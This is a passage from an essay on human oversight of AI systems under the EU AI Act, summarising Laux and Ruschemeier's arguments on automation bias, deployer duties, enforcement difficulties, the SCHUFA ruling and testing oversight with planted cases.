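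Defenders of named responsibility can reply that when nobody in particular is responsible, nobody acts. To address this, each person should be responsible only for what they can control. The AI Act places its main duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the employee using the system, and requires the deployer to give overseers authority and support. M-25-21 requires an official to sign for the risk of each high-impact use. If that system later fails because the agency understaffed its oversight, reviewers can examine the official's decision as well as the operator's.

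### A legal duty to be aware of bias

Laux and Ruschemeier raise a narrower objection to the AI Act, which is that Article 14 names only one cognitive bias, automation bias. As far as they know, it is the first provision of EU law to name any. Human overseers make other mistakes too, including trusting the system too little, as the airport screeners did when they ignored correct alarms. A provider worried about Article 14 might fill its screens with warnings that encourage people to overrule good advice. The deployer and the people affected by the decisions would then bear the consequences.

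The provider is also the only party with an explicit duty to make overseers aware of automation bias. But research links the bias to workload, tiredness, training and accountability as well as to screen design, and the provider controls only some of these. For example, a company that sells a triage tool can't stop a SOC from giving each analyst 300 alerts a night. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26, read together with Article 14, gives deployers a duty as well. They call this reading plausible, so a deployer could still dispute it.

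Awareness of the bias may not help much, since neither instructions to ignore the system nor AI literacy training reliably protected people from wrong advice in experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. They would interpret it as requiring measures that make the bias less likely, because Article 14 demands *effective* oversight.

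One defence of the Act's vague wording is that nobody knows enough to write a precise rule. A measure such as having people judge a case before they see the AI's output has helped in one experiment and failed in another, so a law that required it for every high-risk system would be wrong for some of them. Laux and Ruschemeier largely accept this argument. They propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements can change with the evidence.

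Enforcement is harder because a regulator who finds that an overseer accepted one wrong output can't tell whether automation bias was the cause. A careful person also makes mistakes. Showing a bias usually takes many decisions with known right answers, and sometimes there is no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider defines fairness as selecting each group at no less than 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75 per cent and it fails the provider's test, but an overseer could reasonably judge the process fair. EU discrimination law might not follow the provider's percentage either. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine evidence such as the time stamps on decisions.

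A decision by the EU's Court of Justice suggests another approach. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the court looked at whether a lender's final decision rested decisively on the automated score, even though a person formally had the power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under data protection law. By the court's standard, an analyst who approves every suspension an agent recommends is not much of a safeguard, even with formal authority to refuse.

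Testing each oversight arrangement would give the most reliable evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier call this a possible "gold standard" but expect legislators to consider it too expensive. It may cost less than legislators expect where the right answer is known, since SOCs and airports can already plant test cases. A school district could go further and test the whole chain. After warning the police, it would send out a false gun alert, have the reviewers cancel it, and see whether anyone still called for officers.
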